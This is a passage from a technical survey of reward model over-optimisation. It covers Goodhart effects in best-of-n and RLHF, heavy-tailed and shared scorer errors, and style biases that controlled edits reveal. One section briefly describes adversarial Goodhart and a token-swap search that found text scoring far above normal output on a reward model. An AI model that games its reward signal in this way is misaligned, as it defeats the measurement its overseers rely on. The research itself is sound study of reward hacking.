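### Four Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four types, from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the three-part model, where choosing answers by a noisy score partly selects for noise. Causal Goodhart occurs when the score relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, as in the length example. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches answers unlike the training data, where the link between score and quality weakens. In adversarial Goodhart, the model being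 optimised actively manipulates the score.

With independent normal errors, regressional Goodhart slows the rise in true quality but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimised answers against the smaller ones. In their experiments, the gold score did reverse, rising and then falling. For best-of-n it followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it peaked at d = α/(2β). They attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, and found that β was smaller for larger reward models.

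### Heavy-tailed errors

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. When errors are normal, a very high score usually means that both the quality and the error are high, but when they are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from a single huge error and is weak evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold returns to the ordinary average as the threshold rises. The KL penalty in RLHF doesn't rule this out, because a model could produce a few answers with enormous errors and so reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point.

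*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when quality has a fixed maximum. As n grows, true quality approaches the maximum if the reward model's errors are normal. It levels off below the maximum if they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed. In simulations up to n = 512, quality clearly rose and then fell when errors followed Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, quality rose throughout. The theory predicts an eventual fall there too, so quality that rises up to n = 512 may still fall at larger n.

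The tails matter because best-of-n picks answers from them more often as n grows. The winner comes from the top 1% of answers by score with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for n = 16, 47% for n = 64 and 99% for n = 512. A reward model that is reliable on nearly all answers could therefore still choose badly at large n.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They take this as a sign that its errors are light-tailed too, though the evidence is indirect. Gui and colleagues tested whether the spread of the top scores could predict where limiting n would help, and found that it did no better than guessing.

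### Errors that depend on quality

Normal errors can also cause a reversal if they vary more for bad answers than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then gets worse. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

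n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula relies on a large-n approximation, so the 7 is rough, but a modest difference in spread can decide whether n = 64 is too many. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, errors of this kind could make the selected answer worse than one chosen at random.

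Gui and colleagues also checked 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 pairings of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With InternLM2-7B as the guide scorer, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random. This failure seems uncommon, at least with up to 32 answers per prompt, since it occurred on only one of the five tasks.

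### Unfamiliar answers and deliberate exploitation

In the three-part model, every answer has the same error variance. But a reward model is probably less reliable on answers unlike its training data, and a larger search finds more such answers. Yu and colleagues sampled up to n = 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used an open reward model, OASST, to choose one. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In their linear theory, true quality keeps rising with n, so the theory doesn't predict these falls.

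To test whether unusual answers were responsible, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then penalised answers whose features it predicted poorly. With the penalty, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 was 81.1%. But choosing the most predictable answer, ignoring the reward model's score, gave 80.3%, and on the other two benchmarks it beat combining the score with the penalty. Some of the recovery may therefore come from typical answers being right more often, rather than from fixing the reward model's errors.

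If the outside scorers learned from data similar to the guide scorer's, they may misjudge the same unusual answers. Errors specific to the guide scorer will lower the transfer ratio as n grows.

Deliberate exploitation is a more serious departure from the three-part model, because the chosen answer's error is no longer a random draw. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their language models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable ones. Kwa and colleagues searched for exploits with an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score from Starling 7B-alpha. The highest-scoring text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. Llama had practically no chance of writing that text, so best-of-n would almost never encounter it. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible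 texts, and a stronger method might find higher scores.

### Accuracy and over-optimisation

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks correctly. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examine how well accuracy predicts over-optimisation. Their theory assumes that regressional Goodhart is the only effect and that quality and error are normal. If ρ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, the true gain is ρ² times the guide scorer's gain. They calculate the corresponding accuracy numerically, but the integral also has a simple solution:

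accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

In the worked example, ρ² is 0.5 and accuracy is 75%. About 90% of the guide scorer's gain would be real at 90% accuracy, and about 21% at 65% accuracy.

Even under these assumptions, accuracy doesn't determine the transfer ratio. With the same guide scorer accuracy and the same true gain, an outside scorer would show a gain of 1.25 if all the error in the example were specific, and 2.50 if it were all shared.

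Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the "golden" standard, with the other nine as guide scorers. They measured the gain in the golden score from optimising against a guide scorer, divided by the gain from optimising against the golden model directly. This ratio's Spearman correlation with the guide scorer's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but guide scorers with similar accuracy could produce quite different ratios. With one golden model, the golden score hardly fell as n grew, which fits regressional Goodhart. But with another, it fell under nearly every guide scorer, and Wen and colleagues suggest other Goodhart effects were involved.

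Flipped labels are an artificial source of error, but existing open reward models showed a similar pattern. Models with higher benchmark accuracy tended to choose better answers from 32 candidates, though the quality of the chosen answers varied considerably between models of similar accuracy.

Gui and colleagues report a simulated scorer that ranked 83% of pairs correctly and still produced a reversal. On real answers, however, a scorer's accuracy was a good predictor of whether limiting n would help. Given a random pair of cases, one where it helped and one where it didn't, accuracy correctly distinguished them 97% of the time. A statistic designed to measure the quality of the top-scoring answers did so 98% of the time, but limiting n clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, too few to say which predictor is better.

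Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the model is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of those scores, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the bound ten times longer. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The variance depends on the language model's answers as well as on the reward model, so the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly. A small gain after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward model ranks answers badly.

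## How far open reward models agree on the same answers

In the three-part model, the correlation between two scorers on unselected answers determines how much of a gain transfers from one to the other. A simple way to study this agreement is to give many reward models the same fixed answers. Because no search or training changes the answers, any difference in the scores comes from the reward models.

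### One-word answers

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 words and word fragments for models based on Meta's Llama 3, and 256,000 for those based on Google's Gemma 2. Nine of the models were in the top twenty of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in January 2025. The tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

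The scores had very different scales. These are the figures for six of the ten, over the tokens that all the vocabularies share:

| Reward model | Mean score | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 16.6 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| ArmoRM | 0.03 | under 0.032 | 1.06 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | −0.14 | 0.18 | 1.76 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | −9.3 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −18.7 | 2.4 | 1.12 |
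| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −30.4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |

The two Skywork models based on Gemma have the same base model and size, but the earlier version's scores have more than three times the spread of v0.2's. An analyst therefore can't reuse a tolerance for ties or a reference standard deviation after switching to a new version of a scorer.

The scores from all ten models had positive skew, with most words scoring low and a few scoring much higher. The gap between two good words therefore tends to be larger than the gap between two bad ones. A revision that turns a terrible answer into a poor one may earn a small benefit score for this reason alone. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because it rescales the scores without changing their skew.

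Every pair of models had a positive rank correlation, but the strength varied considerably, even between models from the same developer. The 2-billion-parameter GRM model, based on Gemma, ranked "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope", while the 3-billion-parameter GRM model, based on Llama, ranked "freedom" first. Changing the answer from "love" to "freedom" raises the score by about 1.1 under the Llama version and lowers it under the Gemma version. Changing "love" to "LOVE" raises the score by 0.97 under the Llama version but by only about 0.2 under the Gemma version. On the Bradley-Terry interpretation, the 0.97 gain corresponds to a 72% chance that a judge prefers the capitals.

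The bottoms of the two lists differ even more. The Gemma version gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the Llama version gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues read the first pattern as a trace of training for harmlessness and the second as a trace of training for helpfulness.

Agreement also depended on the question. When the question used "best" instead of "greatest", nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing ever, only five of the ten distinguished more finely among negative words.

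### Agreement with each other and with people

Many tokens are fragments that nobody would give as an answer, so agreement over a whole vocabulary is hard to interpret. Christian and colleagues also used about 7,500 items from the website EloEverything. Visitors to the site see two things from Wikipedia, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million of these choices from about 12,500 people. The reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

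Kendall's τ between pairs of reward models averaged 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put 77.5% of item pairs in the same order on average, compared with 50% by chance. If a revision replaced one random item with another, two models would agree that often on whether it was an improvement.

The τ between each reward model and the website's visitors averaged only 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. On average, a model ordered 64.5% of pairs the same way the visitors did. The reward models agreed with one another more than with the visitors, which is what would happen if the models shared errors.

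A rough calculation shows how large the shared errors could be. For normally distributed scores, τ converts to an ordinary correlation r by the formula r = sin(πτ/2), so the two averages become 0.76 and 0.44. If the visitors' ratings measured true quality perfectly, then under the three-part model quality would account for 0.44², or 19%, of the variance in a typical score, shared error for 57%, and specific error for 24%.

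This is probably too pessimistic. Some items had only six comparisons, visitors saw pictures that the reward models didn't, and the website's visitors aren't a representative sample. Part of the 57% may be reasonable judgments that the website doesn't capture. But some of the differences look like errors. "Universe" ranked first among visitors and 320th on average among the models. "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors and 6,591st on average among the models, so low that most of the ten must have placed it near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that mentions of identity groups appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data. Comparing only these ten models with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because they broadly agree.

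The models' rankings agreed less on the top item. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but the top item was "Compassion" for one model, "Imagination" for another, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for ArmoRM and "Sports bra" for one of the GRM models. Best-of-n depends on the top of the ranking, so models could select quite different answers even when their average correlation is fairly high.

### What makes two reward models similar

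Christian and colleagues tested four reasons why two models might rank the one-word answers alike: a shared base model, a shared developer, similar size and nearby positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. Each predicted similarity when tested alone. The regression that best explained the data included only leaderboard position (coefficient 0.69) and base model (0.05). These two factors accounted for 80% of the variation. The researchers conclude that reward models inherit quirks from their base models that the benchmark does not capture.

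The regression can't separate these causes very well, though. The models at positions 2, 3 and 5 are all 27-billion-parameter models based on Gemma 2, and those at 10, 11 and 12 are all 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3.1. Many of the pairs that are close on the leaderboard therefore also share a base model, and some of the effect attributed to closeness may come from the shared base. Ten models also make only 45 pairs, and each model appears in nine of them, so the pairs aren't independent evidence.

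The Skywork-Reward-V2 models provide cleaner evidence that the base model matters. Skywork's developers trained them all on the same collection of preference pairs, so two of the same size differ mainly in their base. Malik and colleagues report that, on RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1 scored 66.3 on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, and the one based on Qwen3 scored 50.0. Their maths scores were almost level, at 77.6 and 77.0.

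### Easier and harder topics

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, compared five open reward models with their own scorer on full-length answers about four topics. Their scorer is based on the document in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers turned this document into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. A language model grades an answer on each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of the grades. To set the weights, the researchers had the same language model read the document and rank sample answers, then fitted the weights to its rankings. They built three versions of the scorer, one each with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

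The five reward models were Skywork-Reward-V2 in three sizes, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a much smaller kind of language model.

| Topic | Answers compared | Main difference between answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harm | 799 (792 for GPT-OSS) | From full help with a harmful request to a refusal |
| Sycophancy | 1,000 (998 for GPT-OSS) | Feedback on a text, with ratings from 1 to 5 |
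| Political values | 1,800 | How strongly the answer argues for each side |
| Discrimination | 400 | Which of two jobs it recommends |

On helpfulness and harm, the Gemma and Qwen versions of the rubric agreed with the reward models about as closely as the reward models agreed with one another. For a variant that could not give good behaviours negative weights or bad behaviours positive weights, the Spearman correlations were 0.69 to 0.91. If the scores were roughly normal, two scorers with these correlations would order 75% to 87% of answer pairs the same way. The GPT-OSS version without this restriction reached only 0.35 to 0.45, or 62% to 65% of pairs. Since the reward models were the same in every comparison, the difference probably comes from how GPT-OSS graded and ranked the answers.

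Agreement with the rubric was lower on the other three topics. This makes sense because a refusal is easy to tell apart from harmful instructions, while one job recommendation may be no better than another. The researchers wrote the candidate answers to differ as much as possible in the relevant respect. Ordinary revisions make smaller changes, so scorers might agree less often about them.

These correlations appear to pool answers to many prompts, so the scorers' arbitrary constants may have raised or lowered them.

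Gaebler and colleagues caution that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't necessarily desirable, because models trained on preference data can reward faults such as sycophancy. To show how several scorers could acquire the same fault, they changed a growing share of the labels in 400 pairs of job recommendations to favour the job that matched a gender stereotype. They then trained all five reward models further on these labels and used each to choose training answers for a language model. The bias passed through the reward models into the language models, and even affected which films they recommended to men and women. It had much less effect when the rubric chose the answers. Having several different base models didn't protect the five reward models from the bad labels.

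### The same answers under different requests

People asking for the same information may want different kinds of answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to this. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers, which language models wrote in clearly different styles, varying in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each set comes with four requests, and a different answer fits each one. In a set defining armed robbery, for example, one request is for a precise legal definition, and another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

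A scorer that ranked the four answers the same way for every request would get 50% of pairwise comparisons right and choose the best answer 25% of the time. Of the 24 scorers tested, the 8-billion-parameter, Qwen3-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model had the highest pairwise accuracy, at 70%, and chose the best answer 49% of the time. A scorer would also reach 70% by adapting correctly to the request on 40% of pairs and applying a fixed preference to the rest. Two scorers with different fixed preferences could therefore often disagree about revisions that mainly change style.

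Each request also had two paraphrases. The same Skywork model kept all four answers in the same order under all three wordings only 58% of the time. Some of the disagreement between scorers in any study that uses one wording per prompt may therefore come from the wording. Generative models that ranked all four answers at once were less consistent. Qwen3-235B, used this way, matched the Skywork model's pairwise accuracy almost exactly, but its rankings stayed the same under all three wordings only 16% of the time.

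Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users' preferences might give different results. *RMGAP* also compares each scorer with the intended answer and with itself, not with the other scorers.

### Shared lineages

If two reward models learned from the same data, their agreement about a revision is weaker evidence than it looks. Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe the origins of the five models that they studied most closely:

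| Reward model | Base model | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork's 80,000 pairs |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Derived from Skywork's pairs, with grades from GPT-4o |
| ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B | Ratings from several datasets, including UltraFeedback |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback, UltraInteract and UltraSafety |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | InternLM2 7B | Over 2.4 million pairs, from people and AI |

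INF-ORM and the Skywork model come from different developers and differ almost ninefold in size, but they share a base model family and most of their preference data. A mistaken label in Skywork's data could therefore cause errors in both models' scores. ArmoRM and Eurus have unrelated base models, but both were trained on UltraFeedback, and so partly on GPT-4's ratings.

Reward models with a common origin are more likely to make the same errors, but they don't always do so. In the pronoun test, Skywork usually preferred the "he" version, while INF-ORM gave the "she" version the higher score in about 47% of pairs, which is not significantly different from half. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that a model's gender preference depends largely on the individual training run.

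Model names and summary tables don't always give a reward model's full lineage. A developer can start from someone else's finished reward model instead of an ordinary chat model, and the new model may inherit some of the old one's preferences. A table that gives only the original base, such as "Llama 3.1", would not show the intermediate reward model. The developer's own description is worth checking before counting two scorers as separate.

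Of the five models in the table, Skywork, Eurus and InternLM2 are probably the most independent, since they have different base models and share no named dataset. Some evidence suggests that using different base models helps. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher RewardBench scores were more likely to avoid racial stereotypes, but the relationship disappeared when they compared models within the same base family. Scorers from one family may therefore share a tendency that a scorer from another family lacks.

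Even the models in this combination have a lot in common. Developers tend to judge their models by the same public benchmarks, language models provide many of the preference labels, and all the base models learned from large collections of existing text. Christian and colleagues found that when the question asked for the best thing ever, all ten of their reward models gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words are more common in English, and after the researchers accounted for this, the effect remained clear in only two models. When the question asked for the worst thing, it remained in eight. The researchers suspect this preference for common words comes from the base models, in which case choosing a different base wouldn't remove it.

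Overlap between errors quickly reduces the value of extra scorers. If the errors of K scorers have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the scorers reduces error as much as averaging

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For five scorers and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.7. The correlation in this formula is between errors, so the agreement between two sets of scores isn't enough to estimate it.

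Low agreement between reward models isn't a sign of useful independence, since a scorer that returned random numbers would also be independent of the others. The OpenAssistant model in the comparison by Gaebler and colleagues probably has less in common with Skywork-Reward-V2 than QRM-Gemma does, but it is also older and much smaller, and some of its disagreements may be mistakes.

### Agreement about which reward model is best

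Benchmarks can rank reward models similarly even when the models disagree on particular answers. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared the RewardBench scores of 24 models with their average accuracy on tests of safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.80, so models that did well on one usually did well on the other. Much of this correlation came from the difference between dedicated reward models and chat models used as scorers. Among the 13 dedicated reward models alone, the correlation was 0.48 and not statistically significant.

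Even a correlation of 1 would reveal little about whether two scorers agree on any one pair of answers. If their accuracies on the same labelled pairs are a₁ and a₂, and these add up to at least 1, the share of pairs they agree on can range from a₁ + a₂ − 1 to 1 − |a₁ − a₂|. On *RMGAP*, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 had pairwise accuracies of 70% and 68%. They could therefore agree on anywhere from 38% to 98% of the pairs, and would agree on about 57% if their errors were unrelated.

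Which of the same two models scores better also depends on the test. The Qwen3 version was slightly ahead on *RMGAP*, but the Llama version led by 5.7 points on RewardBench 2. Benchmarks like RewardBench 2 mostly compare a correct answer with clearly faulty ones, whereas a revision often replaces one acceptable answer with another. Two scorers with excellent benchmark results may have had little training on that kind of choice, and may therefore disagree on it.

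The best scorer for training may not be the best one for checking the result. Malik and colleagues found that RLHF can work much less well when the reward model comes from a different lineage than the language model it trains. A developer therefore has good reason to choose a guide scorer from the language model's own family, but an outside scorer is more informative if it comes from a different family.

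## What controlled edits show about each reward model's preferences

Researchers can find which features of an answer make two reward models disagree by changing one feature, such as length, and recording how each model's score changes. Correlations between the scores show only how closely the models agree. Changing only one feature is hard because the language models that do the editing tend to change others as well.

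### Separating an edit from the editor's habits

The difference between a reward model's average scores for positive and negative film reviews may not show whether the model favours positive sentiment. If the negative reviews also contain more typos, the difference mixes the effect of typos with the effect of sentiment.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to reverse the sentiment of each review, aiming to change nothing else. But the model, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typos too, whatever feature it was supposed to change. The difference between an original and its rewrite therefore includes these unintended changes.

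To solve this, GPT-4o rewrites the text twice, first switching the feature and then switching it back in its own rewrite. The comparison uses only the two rewrites. Both have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it. For answers that originally lack the feature, the estimated effect is the average of

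r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

For answers that originally have it, the estimate is the average of

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

The overall effect is the mean of these two averages, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The two can differ considerably, because adding a feature to answers that lack it may not matter as much as removing it from answers that have it. The first average is the relevant one for a revision that adds something.

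The researchers tested the method on a feature with no real effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The open reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 gave one of these misspelled reviews a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite and gives a vowel effect of −2.0, while the double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

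Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature being studied. This fails if, for example, a model adds headings whenever it makes an answer more helpful and removes them whenever it makes one less helpful. The second is that these changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. This fails if a scorer penalises typos more heavily in formal answers than in casual ones. Someone also has to judge whether the rewrites changed the intended feature, and the researchers recommend reading a sample.

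For several reward models that did well on RewardBench, the naive method estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. NCSOFT built one of these models to fix several biases in FsfairX, including its apparent preference for long answers. According to RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it looked, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity. The researchers suggest that much of what people call length bias could be an artefact of naive comparisons.

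### What a benefit score includes

An ordinary benefit score compares an answer with a single rewrite of it. If a reviser adds an example and also fixes the spelling and tidies the layout, the score covers all three changes. It can still be used to judge whether the new answer is better, but crediting the whole gain to the example would be misleading.

A second rewrite can separate the effect of a requested change from the effect of the reviser's other changes. In an invented case, a reviser adds an example to an answer as instructed, and scorer A gives the original 1.0 and the revision 2.2. The same reviser then removes the example from the revision, and A gives the result 1.7. The example accounts for 0.5 of the 1.2 gain, and the reviser's other changes account for 0.7. Scorer B gives the same three texts 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, so its score rises by 0.6 overall even though the example lowers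 it by 0.2. The scorers agree that the revision is better but disagree about the example. A study with one reviser could therefore find high sign agreement if every scorer rewards the reviser's other changes.

Reber and colleagues don't apply their method to revisions like this, but doing so would need only one extra rewrite per answer. Their two rounds of rewriting cost about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

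The reviser's writing style may also affect the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model, relative to the median of nine others, and correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with some language models. Two revisers that make the same substantive changes could therefore raise the score by different amounts. Part of the correlation may reflect quality, though, since text typical of a strong model is often better.

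### Changes that should make no difference

A revision that only rewords an answer should have a benefit score near zero. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models on altered answer pairs from RewardBench. Their 28 alterations preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking. Some use fixed templates, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate natural noise, such as paraphrases, typos and machine translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for example by shortening variable names in a Python program.

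The largest Skywork reward model, with 27 billion parameters, reversed its preference on one pair after a few words changed. Ranking accuracy fell for all kinds of reward model, often to below 50%. The classifier model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics alone, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Some of the original accuracy must therefore have come from recognising the box. A reward model that relies on the box could give a revision a higher score just for moving the final answer into one.

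Ranking accuracy probably understates the problem for benefit scores. Most of the alterations apply equally to both answers in a pair, so if a scorer deducts two points for quotation marks, both answers lose two points and their ranking stays the same. A benefit score compares an altered answer with an unaltered one, so it includes the two-point deduction. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations barely affected rankings but changed the scores drastically.

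They also trained a reward model to ignore rewording. Their loss adds a penalty to the usual squared error,

α · [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of answer y and α was 10. The bracket is the benefit score of the paraphrase, so the training pushes that benefit towards zero.

| RewardBench category | Fall in accuracy, standard training | Fall with paraphrase penalty | Accuracy on altered pairs, standard | Accuracy on altered pairs, with penalty |
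|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 7.9 | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 8.7 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 9.2 | 5.8 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 15.8 | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped with alterations quite unlike paraphrases, which is encouraging. But the smaller drops in accuracy between original and altered pairs overstate the benefit. On Chat Hard, slightly more than half of the reduction in the drop came from accuracy on the original pairs falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. On Safety, the model trained with the penalty was less accurate even on the altered pairs.

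### Length and formatting

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length with school maths problems, because a solution can get longer while its answer stays correct. For each problem, they collected a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a version of the correct one that a language model had expanded (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

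| Reward model | Chose the concise correct solution | Chose the verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

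The older OpenAssistant model rewarded the extra words, while the four newer models penalised them. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the preference for long answers. Scoring with a second model can reveal such a preference. If a revision guided by the OpenAssistant model scored higher because of padding, any of the other four would probably show a smaller gain or a loss.

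The expanded solutions went through only one rewrite, so the rewriter's other habits may have contributed to these changes. On the unedited answers in RewardBench 2, longer answers tended to score higher under all five models, with Spearman correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. In the controlled edit, however, the effect of length was negative for four of the five. Longer answers in that benchmark may often be better for other reasons, which RATE is meant to separate from the effect of length.

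Fein and colleagues also found that the models differ in which answer position they favor. When they moved the correct option around in a list of possible answers, the OpenAssistant model did better if the option came last, and the other four did better if it came first rather than last.

*RM-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, has three versions of every answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used it to test a reward model they built from Gemma 2 9B and the Skywork preference pairs. When both answers had the same style, the model chose the correct one 70.6% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.6% when the correct answer was longer or more formatted, and fell to 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect answer was longer or more formatted.

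The researchers traced this preference to the training data by estimating how each preference pair affected the model's errors on the benchmark, then reweighting the pairs and retraining. Accuracy on the hardest comparisons rose to 56.6%, but it fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style had favoured the correct answer. The same weights reduced the bias in 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and to some extent in a Llama model. Since one set of weights worked for several base models, the preference probably comes largely from the pairs themselves.

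### Two models with opposite signs

The software library *reward-lens* reports a direct conflict between two popular scorers, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. It scores pairs of answers in which one answer has more of a feature, such as confident wording. It expresses the result as Cohen's d, an average difference divided by a standard deviation. Positive values mean the scorer rewarded the feature.

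| Feature | Number of test pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |

Skywork penalised confidence and formatting, ArmoRM rewarded them, and both models penalised sycophancy. If the directions of these effects are right, a revision that adds headings and states its claims more firmly could score higher under ArmoRM but lower under Skywork. Scoring it with both models would then show that the gain depends on style.

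However, two or three pairs are far too few to establish this. If each sign were random, with positive and negative equally likely, the models would differ on two of the four features on average, and they did differ on two. The effect sizes are no more reliable. If the differences on two pairs were 1.0 and 1.2, d would be about 8, while differences of 1.0 and 3.0 would give a d of 1.4, even though their average is larger. The library's author calls the results directional and recommends much larger test sets.

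Other evidence also makes the Skywork signs doubtful. The Gemma model that favoured length and formatting was trained on the same Skywork pairs, though its base model is different. A second test in *reward-lens* also contradicts the first. It finds a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a concept, adds some of it during scoring and measures how the score changes. Adding the direction for confidence raised Skywork's score instead of lowering it. Adding the direction for hedging, the opposite of confidence, also raised the score, so these directions may capture something besides the concepts they are named after.

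### Confident wording and agreement with the user

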